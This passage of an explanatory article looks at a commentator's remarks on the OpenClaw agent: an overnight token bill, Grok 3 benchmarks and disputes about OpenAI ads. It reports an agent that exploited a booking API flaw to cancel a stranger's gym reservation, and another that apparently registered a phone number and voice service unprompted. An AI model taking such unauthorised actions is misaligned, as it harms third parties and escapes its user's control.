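That is a fair description of the software. United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* explains that a single program on the user's computer, the Gateway, connects the messaging apps, the tools and an outside language model. The agent keeps its memory in text files that the user can edit. *Agents Unleashed* reports that most of the agent's "skills" are existing open-source programs that call public APIs. It also describes the hype as excessive and agents as nowhere near AGI.

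But a list of an agent's parts is a poor guide to what the agent can do. *Agents Unleashed* also describes a user whose agent woke him with a phone call. He claimed that it had registered a phone number and connected itself to a voice service without his help, then waited until morning to call. Every step in that story is an API call, so it fits De Kraker's description, but people were surprised that the model had apparently chosen the steps itself.

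### The overnight bill

De Kraker's best-known post about OpenClaw was about the cost of a reminder. His agent was due to deliver it the next day, and overnight it repeatedly used Claude Opus, Anthropic's expensive model, to check whether it was daytime yet. Notebookcheck's *Free to use AI tool can burn through hundreds of Dollars* gives the figures from X without naming the user, and ClawDocs' *Cost Management*, a third-party guide to OpenClaw, identifies him as De Kraker. Each check sent about 120,000 tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge, and cost roughly $0.75, so about 25 checks came to $18.75. ClawDocs rounds this to $20 and says it emptied his account.

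The agent was running a "heartbeat", a regular check for anything that needs attention. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026), the project's documentation from mid-January, gives a default interval of 30 minutes and uses Claude Opus 4.5 in its example settings. Its sample checklist includes an instruction to check in with the user "if it's daytime". At 30-minute intervals, 25 checks take at least twelve hours, which is long for one night, but the count is plausible.

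De Kraker's figure is close to what Anthropic charged. When Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, the programmer Simon Willison recorded a price of $5 per million input tokens. At that rate, 120,000 tokens cost $0.60, 15 cents less than De Kraker's figure.

Caching probably explains the difference. A developer can pay Anthropic to store a prompt for a short time so that the next request can reuse it at a lower price. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists $6.25 per million tokens for storing an Opus 4.5 prompt for five minutes, and 120,000 tokens at that rate cost exactly $0.75. ClawDocs says that OpenClaw uses the five-minute cache automatically. De Kraker's checks were half an hour apart, so the stored copy would have expired before each new check, and he would have paid the 25% surcharge for storage without ever getting the discount for reuse. This is an inference from the prices, since neither account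 includes his invoice.

Notebookcheck's weekly figure of about $250 is a projection, and De Kraker didn't lose that much. It assumes that the checks continue day and night. At $0.75 each, 48 checks a day cost $36, or $252 a week. Running them only at night, at $18.75 a night, would cost $131 a week.

The table compares the reported bill with what the same 25 checks would have cost under other arrangements, at Anthropic's listed prices. It leaves out the model's short replies and assumes the prompt stayed the same all night.

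| Arrangement | Cost per check | Cost of 25 checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5, five-minute cache expiring between checks | $0.75 | $18.75 |
| Opus 4.5, no cache | $0.60 | $15.00 |
| Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's cheaper model, no cache | $0.12 | $3.00 |
| Opus 4.5, one-hour cache | $1.20 for the first, then $0.06 | $2.64 |
| Opus 4.5, new session of 5,000 tokens, no cache | $0.025 | $0.63 |

### What the bill shows about agents

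The waste came from the agent's design. Each heartbeat ran in the main session, so it sent the model everything that had built up there. OpenClaw's *Token Use and Costs* lists the instructions, the whole conversation, the results of earlier tool use, any attachments, and the current time. The model needed only the time. An ordinary program could have compared the clock with the time of the reminder for free, and called the model only when there was something to do.

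Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* blames overnight costs of $20 on "a misconfigured heartbeat", which is a bit unfair to users. The heartbeat sent the full session every half hour by default, and *Agents Unleashed* names Claude Opus as one of the default models. The January documentation warned that frequent checks use more tokens and suggested a cheaper model, but it didn't warn that a long conversation could make each check so expensive.

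OpenClaw has since added better controls. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, the current guide, describes an option to run each check in a new session, which cuts token use per check from about 100,000 to between 2,000 and 5,000. Users can also limit checks to certain hours. Reminders and other recurring jobs now have their own schedules, so the agent no longer needs to check repeatedly whether they are due. However, the new-session option is off by default, and users who don't turn it on can still pay for the whole conversation at every check.

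Falling prices haven't solved the problem either. Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens, a fifth less than Opus 4.5, but Anthropic's newer models divide the same text into about 30% more tokens. With the same caching, De Kraker's check would therefore cost about $0.78 on Opus 5.5 and about $0.10 on Haiku 5.5, the newest of the cheaper models.

As far as the reports indicate, Opus correctly concluded that it was still night, so the incident isn't evidence that the model was bad at anything. The answer cost $0.75 because of how much text OpenClaw sent, and the bill would have been the same with a far more or less capable model. Nor is the bill evidence about whether agents are worth their cost when they have real work to do. Troy Hunt, in *Weekly Update 497*, says he spent $854 on Claude tokens in a couple of weeks while using OpenClaw to help catalogue data breaches for his notification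 service, Have I Been Pwned. He thought this was a lot until he compared it with the cost of an employee. He spent about $61 a day, so De Kraker's idle checks, left running around the clock, would have cost more than half as much and produced nothing.

The episode has a modest connection to safety, since the agent followed its instructions while its owner slept and apparently stopped only when the account was empty. Nobody has reported De Kraker drawing a wider lesson about control of AI from this. Notebookcheck was more concerned about security. A scan had found 923 of these agents' gateways open to the internet without a password, which could have let an attacker run commands on people's computers or steal the keys to their paid AI accounts.

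### Agents since January 2026

An incident from August 2026 is a better test of "connected APIs" than the bill. Willison (2026) quotes an OpenClaw agent that was using an Australian gym's booking website, where its user was fourth on a waitlist. The agent discovered that the site's API let people cancel each other's reservations. It tried this on the stranger in first place, the cancellation went through, and it told its user that he had moved up to third.

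The agent was running on Opus 4.6, the next version after Opus 4.5. It still had the basic design De Kraker had described, a model connected to other programs, and a missing check in one API made the cancellation possible. But the decision to test the flaw on a real person depended on the model's judgement, which matters more for safety than whether the software around it is new.

De Kraker's remark was about Clawdbot as it was in January, and the coverage doesn't present it as a forecast. His description of how the software worked is still accurate, even though it became clear within seven months that such agents could do surprising and harmful things.

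### How his Grok 3 guess turned out

De Kraker tentatively ranked Grok 3 just behind three tied OpenAI models, which was closer to a forecast. The results xAI published at release supported his ranking it above Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. xAI reported that Grok 3, without extended reasoning, scored 57% on LiveCodeBench, a test of recent programming-contest problems, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 40% or less.

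It is harder to say whether Grok 3 belonged behind OpenAI's models. xAI's charts showed the reasoning versions of Grok 3 ahead of o1 and o3-mini on coding but left out o1-pro, which De Kraker had included in the tie.

OpenAI employees also called xAI's presentation misleading, though their argument was about AIME 2025, a mathematics exam, rather than coding. xAI scored Grok on its most common answer over 64 attempts, but its chart left out the equivalent score for o3-mini at its highest effort setting. TechCrunch reported that both reasoning versions of Grok 3 scored below o3-mini at that setting on first attempts. Babuschkin, then still at xAI, replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts itself, which may have been true but didn't make xAI's comparison fair.

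Grok 3 did well in outside tests. An early version ranked first on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, both overall and in coding. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had early access, asked several models to build a web page with a hexagonal game board. Grok 3 and o1-pro succeeded, while DeepSeek's reasoning model and Claude failed. One task proves little by itself, but the result matches the order De Kraker had guessed, except that Grok 3 was level with OpenAI's best model instead of just behind it.

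So he was roughly right, and if anything slightly hard on Grok. He doesn't deserve much credit for foresight, since he was admittedly guessing. The ranking also went out of date quickly. A week after Grok 3 came out, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much better coding model than the one on his list. IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* (2026) reported that by November 2026 Musk had conceded that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, could not compete with its AI rivals. Anthropic and Google were paying SpaceX billions of dollars to rent its computing power.

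### Remarks about OpenAI and Anthropic

In December 2025, De Kraker, a paying subscriber to OpenAI's ChatGPT, complained on X that it had shown him an ad for the retail chain Target while he was asking about BitLocker, Windows's disk-encryption tool. Other subscribers had posted similar complaints.

OpenAI's response was rather muddled. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, denied that the company was testing ads and said any screenshots were either not real or not ads. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, agreed that anything resembling an ad needed to be handled with care and said the company "fell short". OpenAI described the messages as suggestions to use other companies' apps inside ChatGPT, and turned them off.

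If nobody paid for the Target message, De Kraker was, strictly speaking, wrong to call it an advertisement. His complaint was still reasonable, because a shopping suggestion in the middle of a question about encryption looks like an advertisement, and a subscriber can't tell whether anyone paid for it. OpenAI began testing real advertisements in February 2026, but only on its free and cheapest plans.

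In early 2026, Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon because it refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. De Kraker's reported comment on the company was a joke about Claude advising Dario Amodei, its chief executive, on what to do. The joke isn't evidence of which side De Kraker supported or what he thinks about military uses of AI.
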